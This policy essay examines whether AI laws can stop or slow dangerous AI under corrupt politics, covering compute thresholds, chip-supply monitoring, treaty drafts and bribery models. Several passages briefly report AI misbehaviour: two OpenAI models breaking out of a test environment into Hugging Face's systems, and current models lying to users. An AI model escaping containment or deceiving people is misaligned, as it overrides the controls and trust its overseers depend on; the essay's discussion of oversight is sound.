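# Can laws stop or slow dangerous AI if politics is corrupt?

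## The argument that corruption makes AI laws useless

The argument from corruption is an objection to restricting artificial intelligence by law. Many people who fear that the most capable AI systems could escape human control, or help someone kill large numbers of people, want governments to limit or forbid their development. Objectors reply that these governments are too corrupt to do so effectively. They argue that legislators depend on industry donors, officials move back and forth between agencies and the companies they oversee, and leaders have friends to reward. They expect such governments to pass no laws, ineffective laws, or laws that serve whoever wrote them.

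Someone can accept this argument and still think AI is extremely dangerous. Campaigners therefore have to show that a flawed government can still pass and enforce a law that matters, because more evidence of danger doesn't answer the objection.

Polls suggest that many Americans want the government to regulate AI but have little confidence in the politicians who would do it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, in which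 most voters wanted new rules from the administration and Congress but thought they were not taking the risks seriously enough. Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that voters believe politicians are corrupt, since they may think Congress is merely slow or ignorant.

### What the laws would do

A restriction here means any law or binding political decision that limits AI development. The mildest kind is a reporting duty, which lets developers build what they like but requires them to publish their safety plans and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.

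Licensing goes further and allows an activity only with an official's approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Licensing can also exist without a statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's framework for AI models a de facto licensing system, although the framework is voluntary on paper. The White House finalised it in August without publishing it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

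Either kind of law has to specify which models it covers. One way is to set a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A legislature might impose reporting duties on any model trained with more than, say, 10²⁶ calculations, or it might ban training above that number. A pause, or moratorium, is a ban that lasts for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work) with a pause on other advanced development until a new federal agency has written safety rules.

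AI companies have promised to restrain themselves, but a company that can rewrite its own promise will be tempted to do so once keeping it gets expensive. A company that stops alone also gives the lead to rivals that carry on, whereas a law can bind them all at once. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The claim that none has done so is a politician's judgment of his opponents, but the case for law doesn't depend on it. Some in the industry also think promises are not enough. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called industry standards a good first step but insufficient on their own, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils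 AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Regulators may also depend on companies to tell them when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as Gao reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

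As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of the three frontier AI bills before it, and the White House relies on a nonbinding accord with the developers, under which the first deadline falls at the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Three states have reporting laws, and on 7 December California legislators introduced bills that would let a state office suspend models and cap the computing power used for frontier research. The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models and has been able to enforce them since 2 August.

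### Three meanings of "effective"

To call a law useless is to have some standard of usefulness in mind, and people on both sides slide between three of them.

- The law stops dangerous AI: nobody builds it, though somebody otherwise would have.
- The law delays dangerous AI: somebody builds it, but later than they would have.
- The law makes AI safer: the system may arrive on the same day, but with a lower chance of doing serious harm.

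Whether a law stops or slows dangerous AI depends on what would have happened without it. If a law requires six months of testing before release, and developers would have tested for five months anyway, the law delays release by one month. If a law delays a dangerous system from 2027 to 2029, people in 2028 will see risks rising and may well conclude that the law has failed, even though the system would already have arrived without it.

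Without the law, companies might still slow down voluntarily, or another legislature might act. A weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws (preemption) should therefore be compared with those state laws, and it can be worse than no federal law by all three standards.

Corruption can prevent a law from stopping dangerous AI without preventing it from delaying it. Suppose officials exempt one favoured developer from a ban, and that developer is a year behind the leader. The ban will not stop dangerous AI, because the favoured developer will eventually build it, but it will still cause a delay of about a year. If the favoured developer is the leader, there is no delay. So an objector who shows that corrupt governments will never stop superintelligence has not shown that they cannot delay it, and has shown very little about whether they could make it safer.

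### Four stages, and how the odds combine

A law must get through four stages to have its full effect. A legislature has to pass it, the text has to be free of loopholes that allow the dangerous activity, somebody has to enforce it, and later politicians must not repeal, suspend or postpone it.

AI laws have already run into trouble at each of these. In late September 2026, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed a narrower one that tech lobbying had weakened, as Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025). The signed law did not cover the later Hugging Face hack, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first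 rogue AI hacks* (2026).

The EU is a better example of the later stages because it has a law in force. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office acted quickly, sending model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Yet the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). An open letter from several civil society groups also points out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). National governments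 have been slower. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact for enforcement was.

The EU has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The postponement does not prove regulatory capture. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, complains that the changes were cosmetic and only bought time. People who wanted lighter rules for honest reasons were therefore disappointed too. A small staff may likewise be the result of a tight budget rather than corruption.

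Still, four stages are a lot to get through, and pessimism about each one compounds. Suppose that a law has a 70% chance at every stage. (The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) If the stages are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the next, the chance of getting through all four is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24,

or 24%. At 90% per stage it would be 66%, and at 50% only 6%.

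The stages may not be independent. If a single fact settled all of them, such as whether the industry controls the governing party, a law would get through every stage 70% of the time and none of them 30% of the time, so its chance of full success would be 70%. The truth presumably lies between that case and full independence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that politics is fairly clean, which gives a law a 95% chance at each stage, and a 40% chance that politics is corrupt, which gives it a 32.5% chance. Each stage still averages 70%, but the chance of full success is now 49%. Winning the vote is also some evidence that politics is fairly clean, so it raises the chance of a sound text from 70% to 83%.

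This is a problem for the objector, who typically blames one cause for failure at every stage and so can't multiply the probabilities as though there were four separate causes. The objector can reply that 70% is far too generous, since the chance of full success in the example is about 1% when politics is badly corrupt. That is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion depend almost entirely on how likely it is that politics is that corrupt, and very little on the multiplication.

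The dependence can also run the other way. Bills may pass because they are weak. California's governor, for example, vetoed the stronger bill and signed the narrower one. If that is the general pattern, a bill that passes is more likely to be weak, and the chance of success at all four stages can fall below 24%. With a 30% chance of failure at each stage, it can even be zero, because the chances of failure add up to more than 100% and the failures could between them cover every case.

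Finally, the calculation counts only complete successes. If an agency enforces a law for three years before a new government repeals it, the law may still have delayed dangerous AI.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put as strictly as it will go, the argument from corruption looks like this:

1. The institutions that would write and enforce restrictions on AI are corrupt or captured.
2. Such institutions produce rules that are absent, weak, selective or self-serving.
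3. Such rules do not slow dangerous AI.
4. Such rules may make things worse.

The first three premises imply that restrictions will not delay dangerous AI and so will not stop it. Restrictions might still make it safer, so an objector who claims they are completely useless must strengthen premise 3 to rule that out. Premise 4 adds the claim that restrictions are harmful, and one can accept the other three premises without it.

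Premise 2 is also ambiguous, because "such institutions produce" could mean always or usually. One strong law from a compromised legislature refutes the premise if it means always. If it means usually, the argument shows only that most AI laws will fail, and campaigners can reply that they intend to work on the exceptions.

Those who deny premise 1, that the institutions are corrupt or captured, do so in two quite different ways. Some say that money buys less than people suppose. They can point out that Trump resisted calls for more oversight that came from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which is not how a president behaves who simply does what AI companies ask. (What companies ask for in public and what their lobbyists ask for in private may of course differ.)

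Another explanation for the lack of laws is that policymakers misunderstand the situation. The page *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who assume that the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who assume that regulation will fix the problem. It cites an adviser who found in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. Such disbelief would prevent laws just as bribery would, but information can correct it. This view has some support from the autumn of 2026, when Hashim and colleagues saw politicians move from vague statements to detailed bills after a summer of alarming incidents. However, bills are easy to introduce, and the test is whether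 any of them passes.

Other critics accept that the institutions are compromised but deny premise 2, that bad institutions must produce bad rules. Some argue that public anger sometimes outweighs donors' influence, and that companies sometimes want opposite things. Others look to the design of the law and favour a bright-line rule, under which anybody can establish a breach with little judgement by an official. They think this leaves a corrupt official fewer decisions to sell.

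The usual reply to premise 3, that weak rules do not slow dangerous AI, is that a weak law can be a first step toward a stronger one. The European Commission is thinly staffed, but it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards, which it can do because of the AI Act. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees one of California's new bills as bringing the state's existing law closer to what it should have been from the start. That bill was a day old when he wrote, so for now the idea that weak laws lead to stronger ones is mostly a hope.

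Even if AI laws will be poor, giving up on them makes sense only if something else works better. The obvious alternative is to trust the companies' promises, which leaves decisions about dangerous AI to the people who have the most money at stake.

Premise 4 is that AI laws could do harm. A licensing office could protect favoured companies from competition, and a government could exempt its own projects while shutting down everyone else's. Few defenders of regulation deny this, but they argue that the risk is worth taking. Mowshowitz writes that a year earlier he would not have endorsed a bill like California's proposed limits on computing power, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now endorses it because he thinks AI that improves itself could be less than a year away. His reasoning depends on that forecast, so a reader who expects such systems in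 twenty years has much less reason to take the risk.

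## How a law could stop or slow AI development

Training a frontier model currently takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies make these chips and few can afford that many, so a law could stop or slow AI development by regulating either group. If anybody could train a dangerous AI system on a laptop, even honest officials would fail to prevent it, and corruption would make little difference.

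### From chipmaking machines to executives

Governments could halt production of advanced AI chips altogether by closing a handful of sites, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international limits on AI. The study notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' circuits onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet light. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably stay so for some years, because it would have to be so large and complex.

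The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, says in the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. An American law binds Nvidia directly, but it can reach ASML and TSMC only through trade rules or with help from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. It would not shut down China's own chip designers and factories, such as Huawei and SMIC.

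Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are listed under China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch could not identify. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner. Epoch has found the data centres that hold just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

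The chips are also expensive. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full draft of the MIRI treaty. At that price, the 29,000 chips in the example below would cost about $900 million, not counting buildings or electricity. Hardly anybody can raise that much without banks or investors, who keep records. Renting the chips leaves records too. A ban would also deter many investors even before any inspections, because a company whose main project is illegal is a poor investment.

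Finally, a few companies with well-known chief executives do most of this work. The ban bill from Sanders and Casar would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Some of these people want a ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill. A company that broke such a law would depend on employees like these not reporting it.

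Anyone who wants to evade the law needs chips, a building, money and skilled people all at once, so enforcement can fail at one of these points and still succeed at another. Each requirement lowers the evader's chance of success, unless one corrupt government supplies all four.

### Checking a compute threshold

The simplest way to apply a compute threshold is to let developers add up their own calculations and report the total. The United Nations brief warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Pieced together from Koopmanschap and Barten and the MIRI summary, an outside check would go roughly like this:

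1. Inspectors find the chips. They follow each new chip from the factory to the building where somebody installs it, and they look for older ones through sales records, electricity use and satellite images.
2. They work out the most that each site could do by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time available. This tells them which sites could break the law at all.
3. A developer planning a large run submits its code, its data and the expected number of calculations, and waits for approval.
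4. During the run, inspectors compare this declaration with what the chips are doing, using cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.
5. They rerun part of the declared work and see whether the results match. If a site cannot show what its chips are doing, they switch it off.

Some of the equipment for this does not exist yet. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to a plan described below, estimates that monitoring devices for data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Until then, inspectors would need to be inside the data centres.

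The number of calculations is also only an indirect measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for inspectors to check safety directly. The study assumes strong political support from the start, so its optimism is about engineering and isn't evidence that governments would comply.

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ calculations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose a run of that size uses chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, about what an H100 achieves in practice.

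10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

The training run takes 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw about 29 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

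A developer who is breaking the law can use fewer chips and train for longer. The same training run takes 290 days on 10,000 chips and about 19 months on 5,000. Inspectors therefore have to watch sites much smaller than those a developer in a hurry would choose.

Better algorithms make this harder every year, because developers learn to get the same result from fewer calculations. If the number of calculations needed falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold in two years, and about 3,200 chips will then do what 29,000 do now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more recent figure of 3.22-fold a year as one of its estimates, with a range from 1.54 to 6.75. This figure is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a test of hard science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The same paper cites an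 estimate for training itself, in which the number of calculations needed halves every 8.4 months, or falls about 2.7-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a much higher figure of about tenfold a year, but describes the method behind it as quite unreliable.

| Yearly fall in calculations needed | Where the rate comes from | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | Low end of the range for running costs | 12,200 |
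| 2.7-fold | Training, 2012 to 2023 | 4,000 |
| 3.22-fold | Central estimate for running costs | 2,800 |
| 6.75-fold | High end of the range for running costs | 640 |
| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 290 |

At the central rate, the run shrinks from 29,000 chips to 10,000 in about eleven months, after which the satellites can't reliably find it. At the slowest rate, the same reduction takes two and a half years. To keep covering equally capable models, a legislature has to lower its threshold by about two-thirds every year, and each cut extends the law to more developers and smaller buildings.

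### What the proposals would ban

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty to limit computing power worldwide. The four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make training illegal at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference that reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger starts.

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose the lowest of these limits. Yudkowsky and Soares both work at MIRI, and the draft puts the argument of their book into treaty form. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would ban new models on the scale of some that already exist, though people could keep using the existing ones. Scher and colleagues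 chose a low limit because setting it too high could be fatal, and nobody can say in advance which limit would be too high.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring could not reach that limit quickly. The United States and China would run the system jointly, and a monitored run would need approval from both countries' inspectors, according to the MIRI summary. Bribing one side would therefore not be enough. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

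The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on some kinds of research, including work on methods that would greatly reduce the computing power needed for general-purpose AI. The authors say this would normally be a bad idea, but they justify it by the shrinking number of chips in the table above. *Why a research ban?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that if ordinary computers could ever train a powerful AI, any law to prevent it would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private, but suggests that making new algorithms illegal to publish would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. That percentage is a guess, but a ban would plausibly slow the research a great deal, given how much of it now depends on large budgets and on publication.

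Somebody would still have to decide which research to restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how to check compliance but takes no position on that. Scher and colleagues would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. They would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary, but they admit that the political will does not exist yet.

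ControlAI, a campaign group, agrees that nobody should build superintelligence but opposes a ban on new American data centres, such as the moratorium in a bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026). In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, use the data centres they already have, or build abroad. They also call such a ban unilateral disarmament, because AI short of superintelligence is useful to armies and economies. They think each country should ban superintelligence whatever others do, but should limit ingredients such as chips and data centres only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined.

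This division is neat, but it depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a law forbids only the finished product, inspectors need to be able to tell that a company is building it before it exists, and they can do that only by counting the ingredients. Leahy and Alfour want agreements to monitor these ingredients, so they disagree with MIRI largely about what a country should do before the others sign.

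The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and its summary does not mention calculations. It would cover AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first part might cover models that companies already sell. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models already lie to their users, so this wording could stop a great deal or very little, depending on how strict the regulator is.

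During the pause, the new department would write rules requiring developers to submit plans before starting work and to get approval before releasing anything. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, differs from all of these because it includes eventually building superintelligence. It is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of new chips, track down the old ones and move both into licensed data centres that each side can inspect. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models in these data centres, under a limit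 on capabilities that the two countries raise together. They would pause at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans for about ten years while researchers and AI systems work on safety.

If China held the 1.1 million chips that Epoch's data attribute to it, the missing 1.5% would let it hide about 17,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ calculations in under six months. But by the plan's calculations, a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the plan is meant to be finished by then.

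### Objections that do not depend on corruption

Algorithmic progress is the most serious of the technical objections, and it holds even if every official is honest. An inspector who counts chips perfectly still cannot see a better idea. Leahy and Alfour illustrate this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that may have cost $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73. (Cheaper computing presumably accounts for some of that fall.)

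A compute cap cannot stop AI from improving, because algorithms would still get better, but it can slow progress considerably. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithms also improve 3.22-fold a year, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. A cap that froze training runs at their current size would leave only the 3.22-fold gain from algorithms. A hundredfold gain would then take almost four years instead of about twenty months.

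This estimate is crude. The true delay could be much shorter, because companies can also improve a finished model by letting it do more calculations when it answers, and AI systems may speed up the search for better algorithms. It could also be longer, because some algorithmic gains depend on large training runs, so a cap would reduce those gains too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the move to a single new design, the transformer, accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains it measured at the scale of 2023 models (counting on a logarithmic scale). Such jumps are a further problem for a law because a regulator might get no warning of the next one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the calculations needed about sevenfold, or two years' worth of ordinary progress.

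Better algorithms could eventually make large training runs possible on consumer hardware. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines, according to the MIRI summary. If algorithms improved 3.22-fold every year, then after about ten years a home computer could match, in 100 days, a run that takes 10²⁶ calculations today. Even honest officials would then have no good way to enforce a limit without inspecting people's homes. But the gains seem to be much smaller for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that for runs of around 10¹⁶ calculations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold improvement, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. So ten years is probably too short, at least for a single machine. Linking many ordinary computers over the internet is a nearer danger, which is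 why MIRI's draft would also restrict research into that kind of training.

The risk that companies will move abroad is a stronger objection to a ban on American data centres than to a law that covers people and chips wherever they are. The Sanders–Casar bill would bar any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, and a company that moved to the Gulf would still need chips from the same few factories. The host country could refuse to cooperate, but the governments that control the supply chain could refuse to supply it if they are honest and agree with each other. This objection depends on corruption more than the others here, because relocation becomes a much bigger problem when exporters can buy licences or smuggle chips.

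Even if an American government free of corruption fully enforced a ban at home, a Chinese company could still build the banned system. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, estimated in 2025 that an American pause might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact binding only the two countries would last perhaps a couple of years. The delay is about as long as the leader's head start, as it is with a ban that exempts one favoured developer. It could be somewhat longer if the followers learn by copying, because a pause would leave them with less to copy. Leahy and Alfour say that Chinese companies have used public access to American models to make versions nearly as strong.

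A treaty would answer the objection if each side could check on the other. Satellites can spot large sites without anyone's permission, but not small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They also leave open how the United States and China would verify that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home. The AI 2040 plan aims to discourage cheating by deliberately leaving data centres open to attack. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that this could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy the data centres during a false alarm. He accepts that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software development.

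Time is another difficulty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from the book's supplement, notes that the 1991 START nuclear treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. AI negotiators would be aiming for a threshold that needs to be cut to a third of its level every year. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

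China may want the race less than this suggests. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for human-level general AI as such and see AI as a tool for other purposes. *Introducing Plan A* points out that China is also behind, so an enforced tie would benefit it. Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. Leahy and Alfour note that Alibaba openly says it is trying to build superintelligence, so Beijing would have to restrain its own industry as well.

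## Bribery, capture and dependence on donors: what counts as political corruption

An inspector who takes $50,000 to overlook a hidden data centre is corrupt by any definition, but a senator who opposes a ban on superintelligence after AI investors paid for much of her campaign is corrupt only by some. The first premise of the argument from corruption, that the institutions behind AI laws are corrupt or captured, does not distinguish between such cases. It should, because they damage laws at different stages and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

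### Paying for a favour and paying for a law

Bribery is a payment or favour given in exchange for a specific official act. In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2013) calls this individual corruption, in which an official receives a benefit that does not serve the institution and provides a service in return, under conditions that reveal a quid pro quo motive. Bribing a committee chairman would be corruption even if the aim were to pass an excellent AI law. Rose-Ackerman (2018) defines corruption by the damage it does to the goals of a public programme, whatever those goals are, and accepts that corruption can serve noble ends.

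The economist Daniel Kaufmann opened the World Bank's first office in independent Ukraine. He recalls in *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) that a senior official wanted him to deposit tens of thousands of dollars in a private account in Vienna before the World Bank could rent premises. The official was selling a service under existing rules. Kaufmann came to think that people who bought the rules themselves were a bigger problem.

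Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), distinguished administrative corruption, state capture and influence. Administrative corruption is bribery connected with carrying out laws. State capture occurs when firms shape laws and rules through private payments to officials and politicians, and influence occurs when they do so without any payment. The size of a bribe doesn't change its category, so even a fortune paid to exempt one large company from a regulation is administrative corruption (Hellman and Kaufmann, *State Capture in Transition*, 2018). Paying an official to approve an AI model early would be administrative corruption, while paying legislators to raise the compute threshold would be state capture.

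Their evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 formerly communist countries. Where capture was common, the firms that engaged in it grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but business as a whole grew less than half as fast as in countries where capture was rare. The countries differed in many other ways, so the survey can't show that capture caused the slower growth.

The definition of capture has since widened. Kaufmann now stresses that capture is often legal, because the captors helped to write the law, and other scholars count political leaders and parties among the captors. The wider definition covers lobbying and campaign finance, which matter far more in Washington than cash bribes. But it blurs the original distinction between capture and influence, which depended on a payment that was traceable in principle.

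### When a bribe is worth paying

Suppose a firm gains G from a favour. The official who grants it has a probability p of being found out, loses F if that happens, and puts a value v on staying honest. The least the official will accept is pF + v, and the most the firm will pay is G, so a deal is possible when

G > pF + v.

Here is the model with invented but not absurd numbers. A developer expects a new model to earn $10 million a day in profit, and an official can hold up its release for 90 days, so immediate approval is worth $900 million to the developer. There is a 10% chance that the bribe would be exposed, in which case the official would lose $20 million, counting salary, pension and years in prison. The official would also want $5 million for a guilty conscience.

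pF + v = 0.1 × $20 million + $5 million = $7 million

The developer can afford to pay more than a hundred times that. The deal fails if the official will not sell at any price, or if the developer faces a large enough penalty. If exposure costs the developer P, the condition becomes G > pF + v + pP, and a penalty of about $8.9 billion prevents the deal. Heavier punishment for officials won't prevent it, since F would have to reach about $9 billion and no official has that much to lose.

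The punishments in the AI law itself, by contrast, make bribery more attractive. Rose-Ackerman warns that harsh sentences combined with unrealistic standards can encourage people to bribe those who enforce the law. In the model, G includes any punishment that a bribe helps a company escape. An executive facing 20 years in prison and the dissolution of the company, as under the Sanders–Casar bill, would pay an inspector a great deal to ignore violations.

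Now suppose that five officials must each approve the release. Five bribes of $7 million come to $35 million, which is still a trifle. What changes is that all five have to be for sale. If each has a 30% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024,

or about one in 400. The risk of exposure grows too. If each bribe has a 10% chance of coming to light, and one discovery exposes the whole scheme, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each official will now demand about $13 million, and a penalty of roughly $2 billion is enough to deter the developer.

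The protection disappears if one minister appoints all five and can tell them what to do. Requiring several approvals also helps a company that wants to stop something. When five legislators can each block a bill, the company needs to bribe only one of them. If each has a 30% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. American bills have to get past committee chairs, two chambers and a president. Requiring more approvals therefore makes new laws easier to block, even though it makes exemptions from existing laws harder to buy. It also gives more officials the chance to demand money from an honest company, as the Ukrainian official did.

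### Capture without a bribe

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase. Stigler argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes for its product, or fixed prices. It will often prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because it would have to share the subsidies with every newcomer. Stigler's examples include the American airline regulator, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

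In return, Stigler says, a political party needs votes and resources, and the resources need not be bribes. He suspects that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, which makes a congressman's law firm a convenient place to send money.

His statistics support his argument less firmly than his prose suggests. He found that American states in the early 1930s set tighter weight limits on trucks where trucks competed more closely with railways, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as an honest highway department would. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object more generally to inferring a law's purpose from who gained by it, because nearly every regulation makes somebody richer.

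They define capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, one has to

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
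- show that the industry acted with that intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Few famous cases of regulatory capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while being "almost entirely nominal" in its supervision. Scholars have long quoted this letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to adopt the railways' view. They think the case of the airline regulator comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there, there is no full proof that the airlines caused its policy.

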